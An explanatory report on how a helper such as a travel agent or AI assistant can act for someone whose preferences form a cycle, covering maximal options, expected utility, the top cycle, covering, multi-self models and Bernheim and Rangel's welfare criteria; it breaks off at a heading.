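# How to help a person whose preferences are inconsistent

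## What a preference cycle is and why it leaves no best option

A person's preferences are inconsistent when no ranking of the options can agree with all of them. The standard case is the preference cycle, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Decision theorists, who study what makes choices rational, mostly assume that people don't have such preferences. Welfare economists often judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer, but a person with a cycle would prefer something else whatever the policy gives them.

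The difficulty is easiest to see when someone else has to choose for the person. Suppose a client asks a travel agent to arrange her holiday, and the options are the Alps (A), the beach (B), a city (C) and staying at home (H). She prefers the Alps to the beach, the beach to the city, and the city to the Alps, and she prefers all three to staying at home. The agent wants only to do what she would want. If he books the Alps, she would rather have had the city. If he books the city, she would rather have had the beach, and if he books the beach, she would rather have had the Alps.

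### Rankings, cycles and utility

Theorists usually start from weak preference, the judgment that one option is at least as good as another, and define the rest from it. The client strictly prefers A to B (written "A over B" from here on) if she ranks A at least as high as B and does not rank B at least as high as A. She is indifferent between them if she ranks each at least as high as the other. Three properties of her preferences then matter:

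- Completeness: for any two options, she ranks one above the other or judges them equally good.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
- Acyclicity: no chain of her strict preferences returns to its start.

Transitive preferences are always acyclic, but acyclic preferences need not be transitive. A person who prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C, has no cycle in her preferences. They still violate transitivity, which would require her to prefer C to B, because she considers C as good as A and A better than B. A helper needs her preferences to be acyclic, not necessarily transitive.

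The holiday client satisfies completeness, since she has a definite view on all six pairs, but she fails the other two conditions. She need not be confused to do so. Hannu Nurmi's *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences* gives a case with three universities and three criteria of roughly equal importance: research, teaching and impact outside the university. Each criterion gives a coherent ranking, but the rankings are rotated copies of one another, so a person who prefers whichever university does better on most criteria ends up with cyclic preferences. Nurmi credits the point to a 1954 paper by Kenneth May. The holiday client could have got her cycle the same way. Suppose she ranks the Alps first for scenery, then the beach, then the city; for swimming, the beach, the city, the Alps; and for evenings out, the city, the Alps, the beach, with home last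 each time. The Alps then beat the beach on two of the three criteria, the beach beats the city on two, and the city beats the Alps on two.

A cycle can arise without conflicting criteria of this kind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She finds the boxes in each pair equally attractive except for one ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1. So she prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1.

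Economists often summarise preferences with a utility function, a rule u that assigns each option a number so that the person ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when u(X) is at least as large as u(Y). No such function exists for the holiday client, because u(A) would have to be greater than u(B), u(B) greater than u(C), and u(C) greater than u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. Measuring her tastes more finely would not help, because the problem is the pattern of her answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the general theorem that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive.

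### Best options and maximal options

A helper doesn't need a utility function if there is at least one option the client would not want to swap for another. An option is *best* if the client ranks it at least as high as every other available option, and *maximal* if she strictly prefers no other available option to it. Every best option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be best, because she may be unable to compare it with some of the others. Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, explains that this distinction matters partly because people often have to choose before they have finished judging, which he calls decisional inescapability.

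*Optimization and Maximization*, Gray's lecture slides on Sen's idea, describes someone who can save a human life, win a sum of money, or win a slightly larger sum. She prefers the larger sum to the smaller one but cannot compare either with saving the life, because she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent. By the definitions above, none of the three is best, because each has at least one alternative she cannot compare it with. Saving the life and winning the larger sum are both maximal, but winning the smaller sum is not. If preferences are complete, the two standards coincide. When she can compare an option with all the others and prefers none of them to it, she must rank it at least as high as each of them.

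The holiday client prefers C to A, A to B, B to C, and all three to H. She prefers some other option to each of these, so no option is maximal. Her preferences are complete, so her agent gains nothing by switching from the demanding standard to the lenient one.

Strict preference is acyclic exactly when every non-empty finite set of options has a maximal member.

Suppose a person's preferences form a cycle, so that they prefer X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃, and so on up to Xₙ to X₁. The set of just these n options has no maximal member, because for each option there is another in the set that the person prefers.

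If there is no cycle, any finite set of options has a maximal one. To find it, the person can start with any option in the set. If that option is not maximal, she prefers some other member of the set, so she can move to that one and check again. She can never return to an option she has left, because the moves in between would form a cycle. Since the set is finite, the moves must end, and they can end only at a maximal option.

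This argument requires neither completeness nor transitivity. Acyclicity is enough for a helper who makes one choice from a short list. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences reaches a similar conclusion about the claim that preferences ought to guide choice, which requires conditions much weaker than full transitivity. The argument does require a finite list. Someone who always prefers more money, and who may name any sum, has transitive preferences but no maximal option.

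The theorem is about every set of options, and a particular menu can contain a cycle and still have a maximal option. A cycle blocks the helper when all its members are available together and the client likes nothing else better. If a cruise came up that the client preferred to everything else, the agent would book it, and the cycle among the other options wouldn't matter. The cycle also causes no trouble when one of its members is unavailable. If the city hotels are full, the client's preferences over the Alps, the beach and home form an ordinary ranking with the Alps on top. Of the eleven menus of two or more options that the agent could draw from A, B, C and H, nine have a maximal option. The exceptions are the full menu and the menu of A, B and C.

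No option on those menus is maximal, so the cycle cannot guide a choice of the maximal option. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's claim that the cycle "does not guide choice at all" goes too far for the holiday client. She has told the agent that she would rather go anywhere than stay at home. The test of maximality does not separate H from A, B and C, since all four fail it.

### The axioms of expected utility

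Real bookings are often gambles: the Alps may have no snow. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard account of preferences over gambles, or *lotteries*, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The account rests on four axioms. Completeness and transitivity are the conditions already defined, now applied to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes. The other two are new:

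- Continuity: if someone ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between Y and a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.
- Independence: if she ranks X at least as high as Y, she also ranks "X with probability p, otherwise Z" at least as high as "Y with probability p, otherwise Z", whatever Z and p may be.

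Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u on outcomes represents her as maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of a lottery's outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Completeness and transitivity rank the outcomes from best to worst, so the best can be given utility 1 and the worst 0. Continuity places the other outcomes on this scale. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a holiday-maker likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. With Cardiff at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, Bangkok gets 3/4. Independence then lets us replace Bangkok with that mixture of Cardiff and Amsterdam inside any larger lottery without changing how the person ranks the whole. Enough of these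 substitutions reduce every lottery to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance equals the lottery's expected utility.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The numbers show the relative sizes of the gaps between the options, which a ranking leaves out.

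The holiday client breaks transitivity because she ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, but does not rank A at least as high as C. She doesn't break the other three axioms, since she compares every pair and neither continuity nor independence rules out a cycle. But without transitivity the construction fails at its first step. Home can serve as the bottom of the scale, but nothing can serve as the top because she has no best option. Since the theorem holds in both directions, no other construction can give her an expected utility function either.

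People violate the other axioms too, but this does little harm to a helper with only one choice to make. Continuity looks doubtful to anyone who thinks $10 is not worth any risk of death, however small, though the same person would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. The best-known violation of independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In a version with 100 numbered tickets, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 34 pay $2,500 and the rest pay $2,400. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between the same options, except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing in either one, and many switch to the chance of $2,500. Switching violates independence because those 66 tickets pay the same under both options in each choice, so they should not affect which option people prefer.

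A helper who knew all this about a client could easily give her what she preferred, by taking the certain sum for her on the first occasion and the chance of $2,500 on the second. The client in Gray's example, who breaks completeness, still has maximal options, meaning options to which she prefers no other, and her helper can choose one of those. A cycle is unusual among violations of expected utility theory because, even when the helper is well informed and has only a few options to consider, the client may want to exchange whatever he chooses for another option.

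### Three patterns that resemble cycles

A person should check that their preferences actually form a cycle before worrying about it, because three other conditions resemble a cycle and each calls for a different response.

Sometimes the client cannot compare two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences. She may have a preference that reflection or better information will uncover. She may be able to close the gap in several ways, with nothing to determine which. Or she may be unable to close it because the options differ in ways that she cannot weigh on one scale, as in the entry's example of a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. A gap can also arise when a person has several methods of comparison and they give different answers. Nurmi describes a voter who judges two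 candidates on three policy areas by five criteria. Three of the criteria each favour candidate X on a different two of the three areas, and the other two criteria favour Y on all three. X wins if the voter counts by criteria, but Y wins if she counts by areas, because three of the five criteria favour Y in each area. Nurmi concludes that such a voter has no preference between the two.

A person can fix a gap in their preferences, unlike a cycle, by adding more preferences. Many decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that preferences be *coherently extendible*, meaning that they can be completed without breaking transitivity. A client who cannot compare the Alps with the beach meets this requirement if their other preferences are consistent. A client with a cycle does not, because adding preferences never removes the ones that conflict.

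A preference cycle is easy to confuse with a set of incomparable options, especially for a helper who sees only what people choose. Some economists define preference as choice, which makes completeness automatic, because a person who must choose always chooses something. A travel agent's client might find the Alps, the beach and the city incomparable, and pick more or less at random whenever she faces two of them. Her three picks, one for each pair, will form a cycle about one time in four. Yet she prefers none of the holidays to another, so all three are maximal for her and the agent can justifiably book any of them.

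Indifference can also fail to carry over from one pair to the next. In the classic example, there are 1,000 cups of coffee, with no sugar in the first, one grain in the second, and so on up to 999 grains. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a person who dislikes sugar is indifferent between each cup and the next, but she clearly prefers the first to the last. This breaks transitivity. The encyclopedia would count it as a cycle because its definition, which is wider than the one used here, allows steps of indifference in the loop. But a helper needs to treat this case differently from a cycle of strict preferences, because the coffee drinker's strict preferences all run towards less sugar. The unsweetened cup is maximal, so the helper should give her that one.

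Adding a payment to each step can turn this near-indifference into strict preference and create a true cycle. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a device in his body that has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up adds a negligible amount of pain and earns him $10,000. He may advance one setting a week and may never go back. He always prefers the next setting to the present one because the money is worth more to him than a barely noticeable difference in pain. Yet at the high settings he would gladly give up his whole fortune to return to 0. His preference for 0 over 1,000 completes a cycle of 1,001 settings.

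Tastes also change. A client who preferred the Alps to the beach in January and the beach to the Alps in July has a consistent ranking at each date. If the agent combines answers she gave over several months, they may include A over B, B over C and C over A, although she never held all three preferences at once. The remedy is to ask her all the questions again in one sitting. If the cycle disappears, the agent has to decide whether to follow the ranking she has now or the one she will have when she travels, which is a different problem from the one treated here. She may also never have been comparing the same things. The philosopher John Broome holds that the description of an option should include any circumstances of the choice that affect how someone sees it. On that view, the Alps in January and the Alps in July are two options, and a consistent ranking can put the beach between them.

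Broome goes further and treats transitivity as part of what "better" means, while others, including the philosopher Larry Temkin, think that a person can have good grounds for a cycle. The report later covers this dispute, the experiments that look for cycles in actual choices, and the best-known argument against having a cycle. In that argument, a trader could lead the client through a series of swaps, each of which she accepts, and return her to where she began with less money. None of this affects the agent's immediate problem, which is to make a booking for a client who sincerely holds all six preferences at once.

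### Partial satisfaction

No booking can satisfy every preference the client has given the agent. The agent can still achieve *partial satisfaction*, which means honouring some of a person's stated preferences when no choice can honour all of them. He honours "X over Y" if he books X when Y was also available, and overrides it if he books Y when X was also available. For each of the four bookings, we can therefore list which preferences he honours and which he overrides.

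| Booking | Preferences the agent honours | Preferences the agent overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Alps (A) | A over B, A over H | C over A |
| Beach (B) | B over C, B over H | A over B |
| City (C) | C over A, C over H | B over C |
| Home (H) | none | A over H, B over H, C over H |

The table distinguishes the three holidays from staying at home, which the test of maximality does not. An agent who books any of the holidays overrides one of the client's preferences, while an agent who leaves the client at home overrides three and honours none. But counting overridden preferences can't determine which holiday to book, because all three tie.

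Counting overridden preferences also assumes that every preference matters equally. The client might care enormously about going to the city instead of the Alps and hardly at all about the rest, in which case that one preference could matter more than several others combined. The preference the agent overrides by booking the Alps is also not among those he overrides by booking home, so he cannot argue that the Alps are better on every complaint she might have. He needs a reason to think that one complaint about missing the city matters less than three about staying at home. Most people would agree that it does, but that is a judgment about how to weigh her preferences, and she has not made it.

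The same idea applies to a whole ranking instead of a single booking. The order Alps, beach, city, home agrees with five of the client's six preferences and gets only the city over the Alps wrong. No ranking does better, because none can contain the full cycle. Two others do equally well (beach, city, Alps, home; and city, Alps, beach, home), and each of the three puts a different holiday first.

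Theorists have proposed five broad ways for the helper to proceed. He can act only where the client's preferences don't conflict, which rules out leaving her at home but may rule out nothing else. He can repair her preferences by changing them as little as possible to make a consistent ranking, then book the holiday it ranks first. He can leave the cycle as it is and choose within it by some further rule, such as going by the strength of each preference or drawing lots. He can set aside the pairwise comparisons and use coarser judgments, such as whether a holiday would be good enough, or her reasons for wanting each one. Or he can show her the cycle and let her decide.

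## Ruling out the options that the preferences agree are worse

The most cautious way to help the client is to satisfy her preferences only up to the point where they conflict. Her preferences among the Alps, the beach and the city form a cycle, but she prefers each of them to staying at home, and that doesn't conflict with any of her other preferences. The travel agent can therefore defend booking any of the three holidays, but not leaving her at home.

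This gives him a reason that counting complaints didn't. If he books the Alps, he overrides her preference for the city over the Alps, but her other preferences conflict with that one, since she likes the Alps better than the beach and the beach better than the city. She has told him nothing in favor of home, so he doesn't have to decide how many complaints about home outweigh one about the city.

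*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) leaves open what an AI assistant should do when a user's preferences are inconsistent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a short answer in Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. He imagines a person whose preferences among pizzas are circular. Whichever pizza the assistant serves, the person would rather have another, so Russell thinks no AI system could satisfy them. But the person probably prefers any pizza to starving, and the assistant can act on that: "we can give you a pizza as opposed to no pizza at all."

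In Russell's approach, ruling out these options is a fallback. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates the three principles of his book *Human Compatible* (2019): a machine's only objective should be to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. In the Future of Life Institute's interview about the book, also titled *Human Compatible* (2019), he adds that the machine should serve a person's overall preference structure, of which a request for coffee is only a small part. But a person whose preferences form a cycle has no utility function to maximise, so the machine can use only the preferences that don't conflict.

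Russell doesn't seem to expect inconsistent preferences often. He told Carroll that experiments support fairly well the idea that people rank options consistently, and he finds it harder to say what a machine should do for someone whose preferences change. He also thinks a machine that infers preferences from behaviour must assume that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one, such as $1,000 over a lump of coal. Dinner over starvation is presumably another obvious choice, so a machine could be more confident about it than about the choice between pizzas.

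### Sorting the options into groups

Nobody needs a method to see that the pizzas belong together and starvation doesn't. On a longer list several cycles may overlap, and the helper can then proceed in four steps:

1. Draw an arrow from X to Y whenever the client prefers X to Y.
2. Put two options in the same group if the arrows lead from each of them to the other, directly or through other options. An option with no such partner forms a group by itself.
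3. Place one group above another if an arrow runs from a member of the higher group to a member of the lower.
4. Keep the group at the top and discard the rest.

In the holiday example, the arrows lead from A to B to C and back to A, so these three form a group. Arrows lead into H but none leads out, so H is alone at the bottom.

The ranking of groups in step 3 can't contain a cycle. If arrows formed a loop through two or more groups, we could travel from any member of one to any member of another and back, so step 2 would have merged them. If the client has a strict preference about every pair of options, an arrow connects every pair of groups, so the groups form an ordinary ranking with a single group on top.

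The steps also make "up to the point where they conflict" precise. We can say that a preference is in conflict if it is part of a cycle. Every arrow inside a group is in conflict, because other arrows lead from its tip back to its tail, but arrows between groups are not. If a helper chooses from the top group, any preference he overrides is therefore one that is in conflict.

If the client preferred a cruise to everything else, it would form its own group at the top, and if it sold out, the agent would move down to the three holidays. If one of several options in a group sells out, the agent has to sort the options again, because the remaining ones may no longer belong together, as happens without the city.

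When the client strictly prefers one option in every pair, the top group is the *top cycle*, which voting theorists also call the Smith set. It is the smallest non-empty set of options each of which she prefers to every option outside the set. There can be only one. Suppose she prefers every member of D to every option outside D, and likewise for E, and neither set contains the other. Then some option d is in D but not E, and some option e is in E but not D. She must prefer d to e, because e is outside D, and e to d, because d is outside E, which is impossible. So of any two such sets one contains the other, and on a finite list there is a single smallest one. As a shortcut, the agent can count how many other options she ranks each option above, because members of the top cycle always score higher than non-members. In the holiday example, A, B and C score two each and H scores zero.

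When the client is indifferent between some options or can't compare them, several groups of options may have no arrow coming in from outside. The *Schwartz set* contains all the options in these groups. Thomas Schwartz first suggested it in 1970 as a standard of rational choice for cyclic preferences. In *Rationality and the Myth of the Maximum* (1972), he gave axioms that characterise it and defended it as a standard for collective choices.

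The top cycle and the Schwartz set coincide if the client has a strict preference about every pair, but otherwise the Schwartz set can be smaller. In Gray's example, someone prefers a larger sum of money to a slightly smaller one and can't compare either with saving a life. The top cycle contains all three options, because she doesn't prefer saving the life to the smaller sum. A helper who relied on it could give her the smaller sum when the larger was available. The Schwartz set contains only saving the life and the larger sum, which are her maximal options. When the list is finite and there is no cycle, the Schwartz set consists of exactly the maximal options, so a helper can use it for every client without first checking for cycles.

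### How bad options get into the top cycle

The top cycle can grow a great deal when the client changes one answer. Suppose she agrees with everything in the holiday example except that she would rather stay at home than visit the city. The arrow between C and H now runs from H to C, so we can follow the arrows from home to the city, then to the Alps, the beach, and back home. All four options form one group, and each of her six preferences belongs to some cycle. The agent may now leave her at home, although she changed only her answer about the city and still prefers both the Alps and the beach to staying there.

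The top cycle can contain an option that is worse than another in every respect. Suppose a client compares four hotels by price, location and comfort, and prefers whichever of two hotels does better on most criteria. From best to worst, she ranks them x, y, z, w by price; z, w, x, y by location; and w, x, y, z by comfort. She then prefers x to y, y to z, z to w, and w to x, so all four hotels are in the top cycle, although y is worse than x on every criterion.

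| Hotels compared | Better on price | Better on location | Better on comfort | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | x | x | x | x |
| y and z | y | z | y | y |
| z and w | z | z | w | z |
| w and x | x | w | w | w |
| x and z | x | z | x | x |
| w and y | y | w | w | w |

She prefers x to y, y to z, z to w, and w to x, so the top cycle contains all four hotels. But x is cheaper than y, better placed and more comfortable. Hotel y is a *unanimously dominated option*, meaning that all her criteria rank it below the same alternative. It is in the top cycle because two criteria favour it over z, and she prefers z to w and w to x. A helper who uses the top cycle to act on what her preferences agree about misses the only comparison on which all her criteria agree, because the top cycle doesn't depend on whether two or three criteria support each preference.

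A helper who knows the criteria can avoid this by deleting any option that is worse than another on every criterion before he draws the arrows. That leaves w, x and z, which still form a cycle. But often the helper knows only which option the client prefers in each pair, so he needs a test that uses only the arrows.

### Covering

Under one such test, an option X *covers* Y if the client prefers X to Y and to everything she ranks below Y. The *uncovered set* contains the options that no other option covers.

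For the client who prefers home to the city, the beach covers home, because she prefers the beach both to home and to the city, the only option she ranks below home. The Alps don't cover home, because she prefers the city to the Alps. No other option is covered, so the uncovered set is the three holidays, and the agent again has a reason not to leave her at home. Among the hotels, x covers y, because y beats only z, and x beats both y and z. The uncovered set is w, x and z.

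The two examples have the same pattern of arrows. If we rename hotel w as the Alps, x as the beach, z as the city and y as home, the hotel preferences become the holiday preferences. Whenever four options form a single group and the client has a strict preference about every pair, the preferences have this pattern, up to renaming. Covering therefore removes exactly one option in every such case.

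Ruling out covered options always leaves the helper with at least one option. If X covers Y and Y covers Z, then X covers Z, so covering can't form a cycle, and a finite list always has an uncovered option. Ruling out covered options also removes everything outside the top cycle, because every member of the top cycle covers every option outside it.

When every pair has a strict preference, the uncovered set is also the set of options that can reach every other option by a chain of at most two arrows. Home is not in the set because it needs three arrows to reach the beach, through the city and the Alps. The top cycle allows chains of any length, which seems too permissive because each extra link relies on one more preference that conflicts with others.

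Covering also rules out every unanimously dominated option when preferences come from a majority of criteria, as they do with the hotels. Suppose every criterion ranks X above Y, and most criteria rank Y above a third option Z. The criteria in that majority must also rank X above Z, so the client prefers X to Z. This holds for every option that Y beats, so X covers Y.

An option can be covered without being worse on every criterion. Suppose the hotel client adds two more criteria, breakfast, which ranks the hotels y, x, z, w, and quiet, which ranks them w, z, x, y. These orders are opposites and cancel out in every comparison, so the majorities don't change and x still covers y. But y now has the best breakfast. A helper who crosses it off is relying on the pattern of majorities, because her criteria don't all agree that y is worse than x. Unanimous dominance is the safer test if he knows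 her criteria, and covering is a substitute if he doesn't. Covering also has several competing definitions once the client is indifferent between some options or can't compare them. Welfare economists have related tests, unambiguous choice and the transitive core, that keep only comparisons free of certain conflicts.

### Describing the client as several selves

The hotel client told the helper her criteria. Economists have also worked out when we can describe a person's preferences as if they came from such criteria. *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) covers preferences over lotteries that satisfy the independence axiom but may be incomplete, intransitive or both. It proves that a family of *coalitions*, each a set of utility functions, can represent any such preferences. The person ranks lottery p at least as high as lottery q exactly when every coalition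 contains a utility function whose expected value is at least as large for p as for q.

One can think of each utility function as a rational "self". A coalition of selves blocks p in favour of q if all its members expect more utility from q than from p. The person ranks p at least as high as q when no coalition blocks p in favour of q.

We can describe the holiday client this way by treating each of her three criteria as a self. The selves rank the holidays by scenery (A, B, C), swimming (B, C, A) and evenings out (C, A, B), and all rank home last. Any two selves form a coalition. The scenery and evenings selves both prefer the Alps to the beach, so together they block the beach. Only the swimming self prefers the beach, so no coalition blocks the Alps in favour of the beach, and the client strictly prefers A to B. Similarly, the scenery and swimming selves give her B over C, and the swimming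 and evenings selves give her C over A. Every pair of selves blocks home in favour of any holiday.

Hara and colleagues then add the other axioms of expected utility and show how each one restricts the coalitions. With continuity in place throughout, they find the following:

- If the preferences are transitive, each coalition can consist of a single self. The person then ranks p at least as high as q only if all her selves agree, and disagreement among them makes the options incomparable.
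- If the preferences are complete, any two coalitions have a member in common.
- If they are complete and acyclic, at least one self belongs to every coalition.
- If they are complete and only indifference fails to carry over from pair to pair, as with the cups of coffee, a single coalition is enough.
- If they are complete and transitive, there is one coalition with one self, which is ordinary expected utility.

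The holiday client's coalitions are the three pairs of her three selves. Any two of these pairs share a member, so her preferences are complete. No self belongs to all three pairs, which explains why she has no best option. If one self belonged to every coalition, that self's favourite outcome would be a best option for the whole person, because no coalition could block it without that self's agreement. In line with this, Hara and colleagues prove that someone with acyclic preferences of this kind always has at least one best option that is a sure outcome, even when she can choose any lottery over a finite list of prizes.

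If a person is described as several selves, "the preferences agree" can mean that every self ranks an option below the same alternative, and a helper can discard that option. But it is hard to find out who the selves are. Hotel y was unanimously dominated under three criteria but not under five, although the client's preferences among the four hotels were the same. A helper who knows only those preferences can't tell which description is right, so he would have to ask her more, such as why she prefers one hotel to another. Asking what each option is worth to her in money may not help. Hara and colleagues show that a person whose preferences are acyclic but not transitive can strictly prefer one lottery to another and still be willing to sell the preferred one for less.

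### Containing a contradiction

A helper who takes it for granted that preferences are transitive can go wrong in his reasoning even before he chooses. Suppose the agent adds transitivity to what the client has told him, and then reasons as follows:

1. She prefers A to B and B to C, so by transitivity she prefers A to C.
2. She says that she prefers C to A, so she does not prefer A to C.
3. By step 1, it is true that either she prefers A to C or she prefers H to A.
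4. Step 2 rules out the first alternative, so she prefers H to A.

Every step is valid in classical logic, and the agent could have put any claim in place of "she prefers H to A". Logicians call this *explosion*. To prevent it, the agent could use a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. In some of these logics a statement can be both true and false, and "she prefers A to C" would be such a statement. Then step 3 is true because its first alternative is true, and step 2 is true because that alternative is also false. But "she prefers H to A" is simply false, so step 4 no longer follows, and the agent keeps what he knows about home.

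People constantly use the rule in step 4, which moves from "P or Q" and "not P" to Q, so giving it up seems like a serious loss. Supporters of the proposal reply that the rule is still reliable when the information is consistent, as it nearly always is. They borrow an analogy from the philosopher Graham Priest, who compares the rule to the inference that a part of a collection is smaller than the whole. That inference is correct for finite collections but can fail for infinite ones, since there are as many even numbers as whole numbers.

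For the holiday client, though, the agent has a simpler way to avoid the problem. Her six preferences contradict one another only if he adds transitivity, so he can keep classical logic by leaving transitivity out, as the method of arrows does. A paraconsistent logic suits someone who reports that she both wants a painting in her office and wants not to have one there, and even she may only mean that she wants it in some moods and not in others. Such a logic also only limits what the agent may infer, so he would still have to choose between A and C.

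### When every option is in the cycle

The main objection to this approach is that it can leave the helper unable to narrow the options. Suppose the client has to travel, so her only options are the Alps, the beach and the city. The three form one group, none of them covers another, and none is unanimously dominated on her criteria of scenery, swimming and evenings out. She asked the agent for a booking, but he can tell her only that he has no objection to any of the three.

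Having more options doesn't necessarily make it less likely that the top cycle contains all of them. If coin tosses settled which option the client preferred in each pair, the top cycle would contain every option in 25% of cases with three options, 38% with four, 53% with five, 68% with six and 80% with seven. Real preferences aren't coin tosses, so these figures don't predict how often a helper will be unable to rule anything out. But they suggest that if a client's inconsistencies are scattered over a long list, the top cycle will tend to include most of it.

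Someone who holds the view can answer that the helper should have nothing more to say, because the client's preferences don't settle the matter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives this answer for options that a person finds incomparable. It says that a good assistant helps the person make an informed choice and stays agnostic about which option is best. The answer is less convincing when the preferences form a cycle. If the agent books the Alps, a client who can't compare the Alps with the city has no complaint, but the holiday client would definitely rather have had the city. The agent can only reply that the client would have had a similar complaint about any other booking.

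A more useful answer is that ruling options out is the first of two steps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points to research in which procedures of this kind explain a variety of human choices: a person first narrows the list to the maximal options under an incomplete preference, then picks among them by a second criterion, often with some randomness. A helper could likewise narrow the list to the top cycle or the uncovered set, then choose by the strength of the person's preferences or by drawing lots. If the agent drew lots among all four original options, he would leave the client at home one time in four, which he can avoid by discarding home first. But the preferences he can safely act on still don't determine the booking, so he needs a separate justification for whatever rule he uses in the second step.

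How much the objection matters also depends on how much is at stake in the choice between the options in the cycle. For Russell's diner, the gap between pizza and starvation is far larger than any gap between pizzas, so an assistant that only rules out starvation has done most of what the diner needs. A doctor whose patient had cyclic preferences among three treatments with very different risks would need to do more than rule out the options worse than all three. When the differences are large, the helper can at least look for another option that the person prefers to everything in the cycle. But some new options would only make the cycle longer, such as a cruise that the holiday client prefers to the Alps but ranks below the city.

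## Counting only the choices that never conflict

Economists usually judge whether a policy makes someone better off by looking at what that person chooses. If she takes the Alps when she could have had the beach, they conclude that the Alps are better for her. This method fails when her choices conflict. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes using only the choices that don't conflict. A helper who discards everything below the top cycle also relies on evidence that doesn't conflict, but Bernheim and Rangel's evidence includes what a person picks from menus of three or more options, which her preferences between pairs may not reveal.

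Some economists treat choices as clues to a person's underlying goals. Bernheim and Rangel think a choice deserves respect simply because the person made it, so they can judge what is better for her without a theory of her goals.

### Unambiguous choice

X is *unambiguously better* than Y for a person if she never chooses Y when X is available, whatever the other options or circumstances. If she sometimes chooses X when Y is available and sometimes chooses Y when X is available, the two are unranked.

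This relation can't cycle if the person chooses something from every finite menu. Suppose it did, so that X₁ was unambiguously better than X₂, X₂ was unambiguously better than X₃, and so on up to Xₙ, which was unambiguously better than X₁. From a menu of exactly these n options, she won't choose X₂, because X₁ is available, or X₃, because X₂ is available, and so on along the chain. She won't choose X₁ either, because Xₙ is available. She therefore chooses nothing, which contradicts the assumption that she chooses something from every finite menu.

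One of Bernheim and Rangel's examples has the same form as the holiday cycle. Offered two at a time, the client chooses the Alps over the beach, the beach over the city, and the city over the Alps. When all three are available, she chooses the Alps. She never chooses the beach when she could have the Alps, so the Alps are unambiguously better than the beach. She never chooses the city when she could have the beach, so the beach is unambiguously better than the city. But she chooses the city over the Alps when only those two are available, and the Alps when all three are, so the Alps and the city are unranked. The relation "unambiguously better than" therefore has no cycle, although it isn't transitive.

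An option is a *welfare optimum* on a menu if no other option there is unambiguously better.

| Menu | She chooses | Welfare optima |
|---|---|---|
| Alps, beach | Alps | Alps |
| Beach, city | Beach | Beach |
| Alps, city | City | Alps and city |
| Alps, beach, city | Alps | Alps |

The city is not an optimum on the full menu because the beach is available and unambiguously better. If the beach sells out, both remaining holidays are optima, although the client would choose the city. Bernheim and Rangel defend this kind of result with the example of a shopper who buys strawberry jam when it is offered with any one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty flavours. Buying nothing might be best for her, since she chose it, but so might strawberry, since she chose it over every alternative when the decision was easier.

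An agent who knows what the client would pick from all three holidays can book it without using the relation. The relation helps him compare options she wouldn't pick. If he has booked the city by mistake and can only switch her to the beach, he can tell that the switch is an improvement.

He does need to know her choice from the full menu. If he knows only her choices from the three pairs, each holiday seems unambiguously worse than another, so none is an optimum. But if she would be willing to choose any of the three from the full menu, no two of them are ranked.

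Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion ranks more pairs without overruling one of her choices. If another criterion ranks X above Y and theirs doesn't, then she chooses Y from some menu that contains X, and the other criterion implies that she should have chosen something else from that menu.

### Which circumstances count

The client may choose a different holiday depending on the date, the order of the brochure, or which holiday the booking form selects by default. Bernheim and Rangel call these *ancillary conditions*, features of a choice that may affect what she picks but a helper does not treat as part of the options.

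Broome would describe the Alps chosen in January and the Alps chosen in July as different options, which removes the conflict between her choices. Bernheim and Rangel think this also removes the helper's evidence. If "chosen by the client in January" is part of the option, the agent can't give it to her, because he would be the one choosing. He can offer only the Alps chosen by the agent, and she has never made a choice about that option. They therefore suggest describing an option by whatever affects the experience, such as the colour of a car, and leaving out whatever concerns the act of choosing. The January and July choices then conflict, and the helper has to accept that they give no clear answer.

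If a client could face any menu under any condition, and her choices under each condition follow a consistent ranking, then X is unambiguously better than Y exactly when all those rankings place X above Y. In this simple case, the result matches the earlier description of a client as several selves, but the helper doesn't have to believe that she has them.

### The transitive core

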